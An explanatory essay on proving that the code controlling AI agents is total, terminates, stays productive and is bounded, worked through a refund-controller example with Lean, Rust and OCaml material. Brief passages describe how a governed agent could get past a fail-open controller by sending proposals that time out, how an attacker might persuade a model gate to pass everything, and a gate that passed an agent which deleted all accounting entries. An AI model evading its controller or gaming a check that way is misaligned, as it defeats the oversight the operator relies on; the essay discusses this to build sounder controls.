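# Total functions and termination proofs for the code that controls AI agents

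## What a controller is, and what total, terminating, productive and bounded mean

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It reads a request and proposes a tool call, such as a refund on an order, and another program executes it. A controller is ordinary code outside the model that receives each proposed action before it takes effect and determines what happens to it. A governed agent is one whose actions take effect only through a controller.

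Nobody can yet prove much about what a language model will propose. A controller is far smaller, and a second program, called a verifier, can examine it before it runs and accept or reject it. Four basic properties can be proved this way: the controller has an answer for every input (total), each decision ends (terminating), the controller keeps answering for as long as it runs (productive), and each answer stays within a resource limit known in advance (bounded). They are basic in that even a controller that instantly allows everything has all four.

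Working controllers already exist. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) puts one in front of customer-service agents in a benchmark of simulated retail, airline and telecom conversations. The rules for all three businesses total 583 lines of Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Agents running on five Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the controller and none with it. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for tool-using agents, defines the decision as a mathematical function. The function takes the tool, the arguments, the current state and the active policy, and returns allow, deny, or prompt a person.

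### A controller for refunds

For example, a shop might use a customer-service agent that proposes refunds. Each proposal has an order number, an amount and a refund type (card, store credit or gift card). The controller returns allow, deny or escalate (which hands the case to a member of staff), then waits for the next proposal.

```
decide(p, state) =
    if p.order is in state.refunded then deny
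    else case p.type of
        card:          if p.amount <= 100 then allow else escalate
        store_credit:  if p.amount <= 200 then allow else escalate

run(state) =
    p = read()
    d = decide(p, state)
    emit(d)
    run(update(state, p, d))
```

Each cycle of `run` reads an event, makes a decision, emits it and updates the state. The last line starts the next cycle, so the loop is deliberately endless. The code already has one defect, and three plausible changes to it will each add another.

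### The missing refund type

`decide` has no line for gift cards. In many languages the program would stop with an error when it reached one, and the surrounding software would determine what happened to the refund. The system that Sankar and colleagues built blocks a call if there is an error in evaluating a rule, which is called failing closed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users run their own checking scripts, called hooks, before each tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook that crashes does not normally block the call, which continues through the usual permission checks unless the user has set the hook's `onFailure` option to `block`. Letting an action through when no decision exists is called failing open. Depending on how the surrounding software handles the error, the missing line can therefore block a legitimate refund or let an unchecked one through.

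A function like this `decide` is partial, meaning that on some inputs it crashes, gets stuck or runs forever. A total function returns a result of its declared type for every input of its declared type, in finitely many steps. In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) argued for building whole programs out of total functions. He explained that in an ordinary language, declaring that an expression `e` is an integer means only that if the evaluation of `e` succeeds, the result is an integer. In a total language, evaluation always succeeds, so the declaration guarantees an integer. Even the rule that `e - e` equals 0 is unsafe in an ordinary language, because `e` may never produce a value to subtract. In the shop example, declaring that `decide` returns a decision doesn't guarantee one while the gift-card case is unhandled. A catch-all line that denies whatever no other line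 mentions would handle that case.

### The endless retry

Suppose the shop closes that gap, and a programmer then notices that `decide` trusts the amount in the proposal. The programmer makes it fetch the order from the shop's database first:

```
lookup(id) =
    case query(id) of
        found order:  order
        error:        lookup(id)
```

`lookup` has a line for each of the database's two possible replies, and trying again is right if the database is down for a second. But if the agent has invented an order number and the database returns an error every time, `lookup` calls itself forever. A computation terminates if it ends on every input, and here the inputs include the database's replies. `lookup` covers every case but doesn't terminate. The gift-card code had the opposite fault. It missed a case and crashed, so it ended without giving the shop a decision. A total function must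 both cover every case and terminate.

*Theorem Proving*, a chapter in the manual for the programming language Idris, shows a checker reporting these faults separately. The checker reports "missing cases" for a function that takes the first element of a list but doesn't handle the empty list, and a "recursive path" for a definition that consists only of a call to itself.

### The loop that never answers

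After fixing the retry, the shop decides to handle refunds in batches. `run` now adds each proposal to a waiting list and is supposed to answer the whole list when an end-of-batch event arrives, but nobody writes the code that sends this event. Customers never get an answer, even though every pass through the loop still ends, since reading a proposal and adding it to a list takes only a moment.

A computation meant to run forever is productive if it always delivers its next output after finitely many steps. *Monoidal Streams for Dataflow Programming* (2022) puts this recursively: "a productive stream is a terminating first component followed by a productive stream". For a controller, the count has to start when a proposal arrives, because a refund controller that emits nothing while nobody is asking for a refund is working correctly.

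Producing a first element is not evidence that a stream is productive. *Foundational Extensible Corecursion* (2015) gives a one-line example, a stream whose first element is 1 and whose remainder is defined as its own remainder. The stream produces the 1, but computing the second element requires already having it, so the computation never finishes. Similarly, watching a controller defined this way answer one refund request would not show whether it could answer the next.

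Each cycle of the refund controller must finish, but its outer loop must keep running. If a single decision failed to end, every proposal queued behind it would wait forever. If the loop ended, there would be no controller to check the next proposal, and the shop would have to stop all refunds or pay them unchecked. *Inductive and Coinductive Components of Corecursive Functions in Coq* (2008) treats the two requirements as duals, with termination making a function total on finite objects and productivity doing the same for infinite ones. Turner asked how anyone could write an operating system if all programs terminate. He treated the operating system as a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses, and kept endless streams separate from finite data, with their own rules. Manning's *Streams and processes*, a textbook chapter on Idris, describes web servers and command prompts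 in the same way, and the refund controller also fits this description.

### The answer that comes an hour late

The shop goes back to answering refund requests one at a time, then adds a fraud rule that compares every pair of past orders before each decision. With 100,000 orders, that is about 5 billion pairs. At 1.4 million comparisons a second, each decision takes roughly an hour, and it will take about four hours when the number of orders doubles.

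This controller covers every case, each of its decisions ends, and its loop is productive, but the customer has closed the chat long before the answer arrives. The controller answers one proposal an hour, so if a new one comes in every ten minutes, the queue grows by five an hour and each customer waits longer than the one before. Every answer still comes after finitely many steps, which is all that productivity requires. The Idris Community likewise warns, alongside its definition of a total function, that such a function can take arbitrarily long to compute its result.

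The shop also needs a resource bound, which is a limit on time, memory, calls or money that it knows before the run. Any decision that ends takes a definite amount of time, but the shop learns that amount only afterwards, and tomorrow's decision may take longer.

Termination therefore does not imply productivity, and productivity does not imply a bound. But if every cycle emits a decision within a known number of steps, then every cycle ends and the loop is productive. A limit on memory or money alone does not guarantee this, because a program can loop forever without using more of either.

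### Why every verifier turns away some good code

The obvious wish is for a verifier that accepts exactly the controllers that terminate. No such program can exist, and the argument, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, takes only a few lines. Suppose `halts(g)` always finishes and correctly reports whether the program `g` ends. Now write `g` so that it runs `halts` on itself and does the opposite:

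```
g() = if halts(g) then loop forever else stop
```

`g` loops forever if `halts` reports that it ends, and stops if `halts` reports that it never ends. Either report is wrong, so no such `halts` can exist. This is the halting problem, and Henry Gordon Rice later extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle you can find out whether a program stops by running it until it either stops or repeats an earlier state. This method is of little use in practice because a machine with a million two-state parts has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states, far too many to wait for it to work through.

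A verifier that always finishes must therefore make mistakes, but its designers can choose which kind. A sound verifier never accepts code that lacks the property it checks, so its only mistakes are refusals of code that has the property. A verifier that makes such mistakes is called incomplete. These mistakes are preferable for a controller because a needless refusal takes up a programmer's afternoon, while a wrong acceptance can stop the refund desk from working.

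Termination checkers reject some functions that end on every input, sometimes because of a small difference in how the code is written. The Lean manual contains a function that counts down from a number to zero. Lean accepts it when the code splits the number into the cases "zero" and "one more than some smaller number". It rejects a version that tests `n == 0` and otherwise subtracts one, but accepts that version if the test is written `n = 0`, because only then can it prove automatically that `n - 1` is smaller than `n`. Idris rejects a textbook quicksort, which sorts a list by splitting it into smaller and larger elements and sorting each part, because its checker cannot establish that filtering a list never makes it longer.

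The programmer can get Idris to accept quicksort as total by asserting that the filtered list is smaller than the input. Idris doesn't check this assertion, so the result is sound only if the programmer is right. Soundness also depends on the totality checker being implemented correctly, and an older edition of the Idris manual warned that the checker might still pass some functions that were not total.

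The refund controller could have the same problem. Suppose the database's supplier guarantees a definite answer by the third attempt. The retry in `lookup` is then harmless, but the guarantee is in a contract and the verifier checks only the code, so it rejects the function. A language with no loops would have ruled out the retry from the start. A more permissive checker would accept it if the programmer supplied a value that falls with each attempt, such as the number of tries left. Every method of proving termination or productivity rejects some harmless programs, and choosing a method largely means choosing which ones to give up. Turner described this as a choice between security and universality, and thought that programming had settled on universality too early.

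### Proof before the run, timeout during it

Many engineers would set a timeout instead of proving any of this. If `decide` has not returned after five seconds, the system stops it and moves on. A timeout works on any code in any language, and it would have cut short both the endless retry and the hour-long fraud check.

Classically, a monitor that watches a program run can enforce only safety properties, roughly those whose violation shows at some definite moment. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives this result and extends the theory behind it, from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies*, to tool-using agents. "No order is refunded twice" is a safety property, but "every proposal eventually gets an answer" is not, because the answer might still come however long the wait has been. A timeout replaces the second requirement with "every proposal gets an answer within five seconds", and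 a clock can show when this fails. But the monitor cannot delay the deadline or make `decide` finish in time, so it can only substitute a default for the missing decision.

What happens after a timeout then depends on the default. Most Claude Code hooks that run a command time out after 600 seconds, and when a hook that runs before a tool call times out, the call continues through the normal permission flow. Anthropic therefore tells users not to rely on a stalled hook to block a call, and offers the same `onFailure` setting as for crashes. If the default fails open, a governed agent could get past its controller by finding a proposal that takes too long to check. A default that fails closed prevents this, but it also refuses or escalates good refunds whenever the rules take too long to run.

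A proof made before the run covers every input. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), a set of machine-checked proofs about governed AI workflows, contrasts this with testing, which can show only that the cases someone tried came out right. If `decide` is proved total, the shop knows before the first customer writes in that the gift-card crash and the endless retry cannot happen. But the proof covers only the code. It assumes that the machine keeps running, it counts steps rather than seconds, and it can't guarantee that a database will reply.

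Even a proved controller should have a timer for that last gap. If `query` stops waiting after two seconds and returns "no reply" as a third possible result, `lookup` must handle that case too. If `lookup` passes the result on, `decide` returns escalate for it, and retries after an error are limited to three, a verifier can prove the decision total, assuming the timer works.

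## Covering every input, so that nothing falls through to a guess

A verifier can't prove `decide` total until somebody writes the missing line for gift cards, but a compiler can detect that the line is missing. Maranget (2007), in *Warnings for pattern matching*, gave an algorithm for finding such gaps and built it into the compiler for the programming language OCaml. The compiler for Rust, another language, uses an algorithm derived from it.

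### Searching for an input that no rule matches

The checker treats the rules as a table, which Maranget calls a pattern matrix. It has a row for each rule and a column for each thing the rules distinguish. `decide` distinguishes orders that the shop has already refunded from the rest, and it distinguishes types of refund:

```
    refunded before?   type
1   yes                _              deny
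2   no                 card           allow up to 100, else escalate
3   no                 store_credit   allow up to 200, else escalate
```

The underscore is a wildcard, which matches any value. The amount needs no column because each `if` in the code has an `else`, so every amount gets an answer.

Maranget calls a row useful if at least one input matches it and none of the rows above it. To test whether the table covers every input, the checker adds a row of wildcards at the bottom and determines whether that row is useful. If it is, the programmer has missed at least one input.

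Most types have far too many values to try one by one, so the algorithm removes one column at a time. If the rows name every value that the column can take, the algorithm makes a smaller table for each value, keeping only the rows that match it. If some value never appears in the column, one smaller table is enough. It holds the rows that have a wildcard there, because an input with the absent value can't match any others. When no columns remain, a surviving row means that the rules cover the inputs in question, and an empty table means that the search has found a gap. On the refund rules it runs like this:

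```
two columns; the first names yes and no, which is every value
    yes:  one row remains:  _
              remove the column: a row survives, so no gap
    no:   two rows remain:  card, store_credit
              gift_card is absent, and no row has a wildcard
              remove the column: no rows survive, so a gap
result: (no, gift_card)
```

The algorithm builds the counterexample `(no, gift_card)` by restoring the values it removed on the way down. The programmer can read it as a gift-card refund on an order that the shop has not refunded before. If the shop adds a row for gift cards, the `no` table includes all three types, a row remains for each of them, and the search finds no gap.

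OCaml prints the counterexample in its warning. In *Variants* (2022), a chapter of the textbook Real World OCaml, a function handles three of a terminal's eight basic colours, and the compiler's warning lists the other five. Maranget decided against listing every gap in the table because one example is enough to start correcting the code, and the next compilation reports any that remain.

The same test finds rules that can never apply. Suppose a manager wants staff to review repeat card refunds and adds a fourth row, `yes, card`, with the decision escalate. Row 1 already matches every repeat refund, so the new row is useless in Maranget's sense and the compiler flags it. Without the warning, the manager would believe that staff were reviewing these cases while the controller kept denying them.

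Rust's *Match exhaustiveness and redundancy algorithm*, the documentation inside the compiler's source code, explains the extra step that numbers need. The checker groups values that the rules treat alike. If the shop wrote its card rule as "allow from 0 to 99, escalate from 101", in whole dollars, the checker would try 0 to 99, exactly 100, and 101 upwards, and would report 100 as missing. The general problem of checking that every input is covered is NP-complete, and a simple search can take exponentially long on some tables. For one family of these tables, Rust's developers found a shortcut that made the time grow only in proportion to the table's size.

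Coverage checking depends on a closed list of values. A language model outputs its proposed tool call as text, and only a wildcard can cover every possible string. The controller therefore has to convert the text into one of the listed refund types before applying any rules, with a separate result for text it doesn't recognise. The checker also can't determine when an arbitrary condition such as "the customer is in good standing" holds, so OCaml and Rust don't count a row with such a condition towards coverage. Maranget's algorithm assumes that every type has at least one value, and if a type has none, it can report a gap that no input could reach.

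By default, OCaml only warns about a pattern match that misses a case and still compiles the program, while Rust won't compile it. A team that writes its controller in OCaml should set the compiler to treat this warning as an error.

### Errors as results, and what `unwrap` gives up

`decide` can have a line for every refund type and still fail to read the order from the database. In many languages, such a failure throws an exception, which exits the function and goes to whatever code catches it. The function's declared type often doesn't include the exception, so a programmer who calls the function can easily forget to handle it.

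The alternative is to return the failure as an ordinary value. In Rust, a function that may fail usually returns a `Result`, which is either `Ok` with the value inside or `Err` with a description of the problem. To get the order out of the `Result`, the caller must have one row for `Ok` and another for `Err`. If the programmer forgets the `Err` row, the same checker finds the gap, as it does with the forgotten gift card.

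Programmers who are sure that an error can't happen find this tedious, and Rust lets them avoid it by calling `unwrap()` on a `Result`. This returns the value if there is one. Otherwise the program panics, which normally stops the running thread. The code compiles because `unwrap` covers both cases, and Rust allows a case to end in a panic. But `unwrap` is a partial function, and a function that calls it is partial too unless the error really is impossible. The programmer has given up the chance to decide what should happen after an error, and the compiler won't warn about it later.

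### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

One call to `unwrap()` cut off a large part of the web for about three hours. Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors, and it published an account of the failure the same day (Cloudflare, 2025). The fault was in its Bot Management module, which works rather like a controller. The module scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, and Cloudflare's customers write rules that use the score to admit or block the request.

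The scores come from a machine-learning model, which reads a file listing the features (traits of a request) to use. A database query generated this file every five minutes. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions. The query didn't specify which part of the database to read, so under the new permissions it returned duplicate rows, and the file grew to more than 200 features. The module normally used about 60 and had a limit of 200, because it reserved memory for the features in advance.

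The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, was written in Rust. It checked the bad file against the limit, and the check returned an `Err`, but nobody had written a rule for what to do with that value. The code called `unwrap()` on it, so the thread panicked and visitors saw error pages. The errors began at 11:28. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06.

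The older proxy returned no errors, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots turned away large numbers of genuine visitors. A score of zero is harder to recognize as a failure than an error page, because it looks like any other score.

Cloudflare had another outage seventeen days later, this time in its older proxy, which was partly written in Lua. Engineers had switched off a rule, and code that ran later tried to read the rule's results, which didn't exist. For roughly 25 minutes, the fault affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) wrote that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of error, and that the Rust replacement for the code didn't have it. That claim is fair but incomplete, because the November failure happened in Rust. The type system had made the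 possible error visible, but a single call discarded that information.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan that followed, identified two places where the software could have contained the November failure. The code that read the file could have fallen back on validated defaults, and the proxy could have let traffic through with a passable classification when the module failed. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had an internal rule against `.unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts, with AI reviewers flagging violations for human review. Its services now fall back on the last configuration that worked. If there isn't one, they fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced protection is better than no service; Bot Management fails open.

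A refund controller shouldn't copy that last choice. Cloudflare reasons that an unscored visitor does less harm than an unreachable website. But the shop may never get back the money from an unchecked refund, while a delayed one mostly makes a customer wait. The fallback to old data also needs care. Yesterday's refund limits are probably still acceptable, but if the controller used yesterday's list of refunded orders, it would repeat every refund it made today.

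### Total functions that guess

A total controller can still guess, because totality only requires it to return an answer for every input, whether or not the answer has any basis. For example, a function that gave every request a bot score of zero would be total.

Arithmetic in Lean is a good example. Division of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) is a total function there, and the Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* gives the value of 5 / 0 as 0. Subtraction stops at zero, so 8 - 20 is also 0. Now suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days and a programmer writes the rule as

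```
30 - days_since_purchase >= 0
```

For a purchase made 42 days ago, the subtraction gives 0 and the test passes. With natural numbers, it passes for every purchase, however old. A fraud rule that also covers every input and terminates could go wrong in a similar way. If it divides a customer's past refunds by their past orders and blocks anyone with a high ratio, an account with no orders gets a ratio of 0. An account number that the agent invented would then pass the fraud check.

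Lean's convention that 1 / 0 = 0 exists to make proofs easier. When Inoue (2025) raised the subject with other Lean users in *Lean does not panic when division by zero*, one replied that theorem provers still lack a convenient way to handle partial functions and that the convention is an acceptable trade-off. It doesn't make the mathematics inconsistent, and it spares many theorems an extra condition about divisors. But Wayne, a programmer who has defended the convention on mathematical grounds, points out that what suits a theorem prover doesn't necessarily suit a programming language. Anyone who writes a controller in Lean, as Sankar and colleagues did, gets the theorem prover's arithmetic unless they deliberately avoid it.

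Division can return an `Option`, which is either a number or `none`, so that the caller has to write a row for `none`. The proof language Agda is stricter. Its division requires a proof that the divisor is not zero, as Mulligan (2015) explained in *618*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. In Agda, the fraud rule wouldn't compile until the programmer had dealt with accounts that have no orders.

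A catch-all row can also hide a guess. *Real World OCaml* has a function for old terminals that translates the basic colours and turns everything else white. When the programmer moves bold colours into a separate case, bold red comes out white, and the compiler gives no warning because the catch-all covers the new case. The book recommends avoiding catch-alls for this reason. The catch-all denial that would have closed the gift-card gap has the same weakness. If the shop introduces refunds by bank transfer, the controller will deny every one of them until customers complain. A catch-all that allowed refunds would let the first bank transfer through, whatever its size.

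The shop could also send the leftover cases to a language model:

```
other:  ask_model(p)
```

If the call to the language model has a time limit and the code maps every possible reply, including no reply, to allow, deny or escalate, this row is total and a verifier should accept it. But the model now decides these cases alone, which the controller was meant to prevent.

There is a safer way to include a model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, study gates, which are checks that decide whether to accept an agent's finished work. They consider a combined gate that passes a piece of work only if a fixed, deterministic check and a second gate, such as a language model, both pass it. Any bad work that gets through the combined gate must also have got through the fixed check. If α is the share of bad work that a gate accepts, then

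α(combined) ≤ α(fixed check)

This holds however poor the model's judgement is, even if an attacker has persuaded the model to pass everything. The drawback is that the combined gate may reject more good work. If either check could pass the work alone, the inequality would be reversed. In the refund controller, a model could therefore be permitted to change an allow to a deny or an escalate, but never the reverse. The `other` row breaks this rule, because no fixed check applies to the cases that reach it.

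### An explicit "cannot decide"

The controller needs a way to report that it has no basis for a decision. Until now the database has returned the same error for an order number that doesn't exist and for a fault of its own. The shop separates the two, and rewrites its rules:

```
decide(p, state) =
    case lookup(p.order) of
        not_found:  deny
        failed:     cannot_decide
        found order:
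            if p.order is in state.refunded then deny
            else case p.type of
                card:          if order.amount <= 100 then allow else escalate
                store_credit:  if order.amount <= 200 then allow else escalate
                gift_card:     escalate
                unrecognised:  deny

enforce(d) =
    case d of
        allow:          pay the refund
        deny:           refuse, and tell the agent why
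        escalate:       pass the refund to staff
        cannot_decide:  refuse, and alert the engineers
```

`failed` covers a database that reports a fault on all three attempts and one that doesn't reply in time. In both cases the controller now returns `cannot_decide`, which describes its own state, instead of escalate, which is a judgement about the refund. Escalating would also have kept unchecked refunds from going out, but during a database fault the staff would receive hundreds of refunds that looked like ordinary large ones, and the engineers might not hear about the fault for hours.

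Neither function has a catch-all. If the shop adds bank transfers to the list of refund types, the compiler will report that `decide` is missing a row for them. The row for `unrecognised` matches only text that the controller failed to convert into a listed type, so it is not a catch-all either.

The fail-closed default is the last line of `enforce`, where reviewers can find it and use a log to count how often it applies. Denying by default is not enough if errors can disappear before they reach that line. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, ignores any rule that raises an error, even a prohibition. The software around the controller must also deny by default, because a machine that runs out of memory returns no decision, not even `cannot_decide`.

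### Whose file is broken

The new rules deny a refund when the order doesn't exist and return `cannot_decide` when the database fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a general principle for distinguishing these cases. Their gates return PASS if they read the work and it meets the stated condition, REJECT if they read the work and it doesn't, and INCAPACITY if they could not determine whether the work meets the condition.

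After a REJECT verdict, the agent is told what was wrong and tries again if it has attempts left. After an INCAPACITY, the run stops with an error, because another attempt by the agent won't repair a broken gate. Only a PASS can mark the work as done, so the system fails closed.

REJECT and INCAPACITY can be hard to tell apart when something breaks. Suppose an agent has to produce a file in JSON, a common data format, and the gate finds a JSON file it can't read. If the agent wrote the file, the agent should fix it. If the file holds the gate's own reference data, the agent can do nothing about it. The unreadable bytes may be identical in both cases, so the gate can't tell which case it is in by inspecting the bytes or judging how serious the error seems.

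The cases differ in who owns the file. Before the run, each task's author lists the files that the agent must never change, including the gate's code and its reference data. The list is meant to prevent tampering, but it also records who is responsible for each file. A gate may return INCAPACITY only if someone called it incorrectly or if a file on this list is missing or unreadable. An empty or garbled file from the agent counts as a finding about the agent's work. The paper proves that, if the gate terminates, exactly one verdict applies to any set of files under these rules, and that the list and the files are enough to determine which.

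In the refund controller, the agent is responsible for the order number and the refund type, and the shop is responsible for the database. The controller therefore denies a request with an order number that doesn't exist, and the agent can correct the number. It returns `cannot_decide` when the database doesn't respond.

Bhardwaj and colleagues adopted this rule after breaking it themselves. In their catalogue of 69 agent tasks, 24 checking programs returned INCAPACITY when the agent's own file was empty or malformed. Broken JSON stopped an agent's run, even though the gate had detected the error and the agent could have fixed it.

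The error also distorted their measurements. To test how reliable the gates were, they made 233 altered copies of finished work, most with damage that a gate should catch. The gates returned INCAPACITY on 84 of these, more than a third, and for seven tasks they judged none of the altered copies. The share of bad work that the gates accepted looked perfect because the count left out the cases they had failed to judge.

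After the repairs, the gates judged all 233 copies, accepting none of the 171 damaged ones and rejecting none of the 62 that were still correct. But the team had used the same copies to find the faults it was fixing, so this result was to be expected. When the team stopped changing the gates and damaged the work in new ways, the gates accepted 23.3% of the bad copies. Sorting results correctly into three verdicts doesn't ensure that the condition for a PASS is a good one. One gate in the catalogue checked that a set of accounts balanced. Accounts with no entries balance, so the gate passed an agent that had deleted all the entries.

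## Proving that a single decision step ends

`decide` now has a line for every case, but a function can cover every case and still run forever, as the first version of `lookup` did. To prove that a function ends, a verifier has to find something that gets smaller with every repetition and cannot get smaller forever. Methods with a broader definition of "smaller" can prove that more functions end, but their proofs are harder to find or check.

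### Recursion on smaller parts

Suppose a refund request can list several items, and the controller adds up their prices:

```
total(items) =
    case items of
        empty:             0
        first, then rest:  first.price + total(rest)
```

The function calls itself only on `rest`, which is a part of `items`. Because the list is finite and each call gets a smaller part of it, the calls must eventually reach the empty list. This is structural recursion, in which a function may call itself only on a piece that it got by taking its input apart. A verifier can check this rule from the function's text without arithmetic, and the programmer doesn't have to write a proof.

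Many functions that terminate don't have this form. Lean's manual gives the example of a function that goes through an array by increasing its index argument with each call and stops at the end of the array. The distance left to the end shrinks with each call, but that distance isn't one of the function's arguments.

### Measures

A measure makes that quantity explicit. If the array has `n` elements and the index is `i`, the measure is `n - i`. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give the usual definition for a loop. A function f is a measure if every pass through the loop, from a state s to a next state s′, satisfies

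f(s) ≥ 0 and f(s) > f(s′)

The values must come from a well-founded order, meaning it has no infinite descending chain. The usual order on the natural numbers is well-founded because counting down from any natural number must stop, but the usual order on the positive fractions isn't, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on decreases forever. Turing proposed using decreasing values to prove termination in 1949, thirteen years after he showed that no program can decide termination in general.

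Lean's corresponding technique, well-founded recursion, accepts more functions than structural recursion because it depends on the values a function passes to its recursive calls rather than on how the programmer wrote those calls. According to Lean's *Well Founded Recursion*, programmers can write the termination proof themselves when the automatic search fails.

### When one number has to rise

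Suppose the shop's fraud rule reads a customer's earlier correspondence. It goes through the customer's past orders, and for each one the database reports how many pages of messages there are:

```
while orders > 0:
    if pages > 0 then
        read a page
        pages = pages - 1
    else
        orders = orders - 1
        pages = page count of the next order, or 0 if none is left
```

With two orders left, one unread page for the current order and three pages for the next, the pair (orders, pages) changes like this:

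```
(2,1)  (2,0)  (1,3)  (1,2)  (1,1)  (1,0)  (0,0)
```

None of `pages`, `orders`, or their sum is a measure. `pages` rises from 0 to 3, `orders` stays the same while the controller reads, and their sum goes from 3 to 2 and then up to 4.

The pair as a whole does fall in lexicographic order, which compares pairs by the first place where they differ, as a dictionary compares words. In this order, (1,3) and (1,5000) are both lower than (2,0), because a later number may rise by any amount as long as an earlier one falls. The pair can't fall forever, because `orders` can fall only finitely often, and after its last fall `pages` has to fall at every step, which it can also do only finitely often.

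A single natural number could not replace the pair as the measure here. If the measure had the value k at (2,0), the loop could run for at most k more steps, but the next order might have k + 1 pages. The lexicographic proof works for any number of pages, so it gives the shop no limit on the running time. If the shop read at most 100 pages per order, 101 × orders + pages would work as a single-number measure, and its starting value would limit the number of steps.

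### Following arguments along chains of calls

Recursion can also pass through several functions. The following pair is an example from Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram (2001), in *The Size-Change Principle for Program Termination*, with the names changed to suit the shop:

```
check(items, log) =
    if items is empty then log
    else record(tail(items), log, items)      call 1

record(rest, log, items) =
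    check(rest, join(log, items))             call 2
```

`tail` removes the first item from a list. Call 2 makes nothing smaller and makes `log` larger, so a verifier that required something to shrink at every call would reject the pair.

Lee and colleagues draw a small graph for each call, which records how the new arguments compare in size with the old ones:

```
call 1, check to record:   rest is smaller than items
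                           log and items keep their size
call 2, record to check:   the new items has the size of rest
```

These functions could run forever only by alternating between call 1 and call 2. The list passes from `items` to `rest` and back, losing an element at every call 1 and keeping its size at every call 2. With three items, the sizes are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, and then `check` finds an empty list and stops. A list can't shrink forever, so the functions always stop, however much `log` grows.

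A program is size-change terminating if every endless chain of calls would make some value shrink infinitely often. The algorithm tests this by repeatedly joining the graphs of consecutive calls end to end until it gets no new graphs. It then examines each graph that leads from a function back to itself and stays the same when joined to itself. The program passes if each of these graphs shows some argument becoming smaller than its own earlier value. For `check`, the joined graph of calls 1 and 2 shows `items` becoming smaller.

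The programmer does not supply a measure or rank the arguments by importance. The same test handles lexicographic descent and functions that swap their arguments. But the number of graphs can grow exponentially with the size of the program, and Lee and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects a fast general method for solving it.

The test also ignores the conditions in the code and assumes that any branch may run. It therefore fails on the array function, where the index rises, the size stays the same and only the condition `i < n` stops the recursion. *Size-Change Termination and Transition Invariants* notes that size-change termination is strictly stronger than termination, so some programs that always end don't have it.

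### Finding a measure by solving for its coefficients

For many loops, a tool can calculate the measure. Podelski and Rybalchenko (2004), in *A Complete Method for the Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions*, did this for measures that are linear, meaning sums of variables with fixed coefficients. For the array loop, the tool starts from a template with three unknown numbers:

f = a·i + b·n + c

Each pass raises `i` by one, so f falls by −a. The tool searches among fractions, so it requires −a ≥ 1, because decreases that could keep shrinking would not prove that the loop ends. It also requires f ≥ 0 whenever the loop continues, that is, when n − i − 1 ≥ 0.

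That second requirement covers infinitely many values of `i` and `n`. Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities, reduces it to a few equations. If a set of linear inequalities has a solution, another inequality follows from the set exactly when you can get it by multiplying members of the set by non-negative numbers, adding them up and perhaps adding a non-negative constant. Here there is one inequality and so one multiplier, λ, which gives

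a = −λ, b = λ, c ≥ −λ

Taking λ = 1 and c = 0 gives f = n − i, the measure a person would have chosen. Several researchers found this method independently, and it runs in polynomial time. In *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops*, Ben-Amram calls it perhaps the best-known result in the area. In *The Automatic Synthesis of Linear Ranking Functions* (2010), Bagnara, Mesnard and colleagues compared it with an algorithm that Sohn and Van Gelder published in 1991 and found that both succeed under exactly the same conditions.

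Some simple loops have no linear measure at all. Li and colleagues use this one, and ignore the possibility that the numbers become too large for the machine:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

Starting from x = 3 and y = −2, the values of `x` are 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 0. A linear measure a·x + b·y + c would fall by a·y − b in each pass. Since `y` can be any whole number, this amount is zero or negative for some `y` unless a is 0. If a is 0, then b must be negative, and the measure drops below zero once `y` is large enough, which can happen while the loop is still running if `x` started high enough. No linear measure works, so the proof needs two phases. First −y falls until `y` is positive, and from then on `x` falls. The pair (−y, x) is called a multiphase measure.

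### Covering a loop with several measures

Real programs have loops with many paths, and a single measure for all the paths can be very hard to find. In *Proving Program Termination* (2011), Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko wrote that nobody had successfully applied the single-measure method to large programs. Their tool, Terminator, collects a set of measures instead, as they described in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (2006).

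Terminator starts with an empty set of measures and searches for a path around the loop that none of them covers. It finds a measure for that path alone, adds it to the set and searches again. In the correspondence loop, it might first find the path that reads a page, for which `pages` is a measure. Next it would find the path that moves on to another order and add `orders`, without anyone having to rank the two measures.

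Checking the result is harder than with one measure. It isn't enough that some measure in the set falls at each step, because two numbers could take turns:

```
(1,0)  (0,1)  (1,0)  (0,1)  ...
```

In the alternating loop, one of the two numbers falls at every step, yet the loop never ends. Terminator therefore checks that some measure has fallen between any two moments in a run that are at the same place in the code, however many steps apart they are. The alternating loop fails this check because it is back at (1,0) after two steps, so neither number has fallen. The correspondence loop passes. If `orders` is the same at both moments, the controller has only been reading, so `pages` has fallen. Otherwise, `orders` has fallen.

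The rule behind this check comes from *Transition Invariants* by Podelski and Rybalchenko, and its proof uses Ramsey's theorem. If a run never ended, we could label each pair of moments with a measure that fell between them. Because there are only finitely many measures, the theorem implies that the run contains an infinite series of moments whose pairs all have the same label. That measure would then fall forever, which is impossible.

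Cook and colleagues ran Terminator on 23 Windows device drivers, the largest of which had about 35,000 lines. It found eight real bugs and raised 65 false alarms, and seven of the drivers had neither. Most of the false alarms came from loops that traverse linked lists, because the tool had no good way to measure such lists. Checking a driver took between five seconds and about 44 hours.

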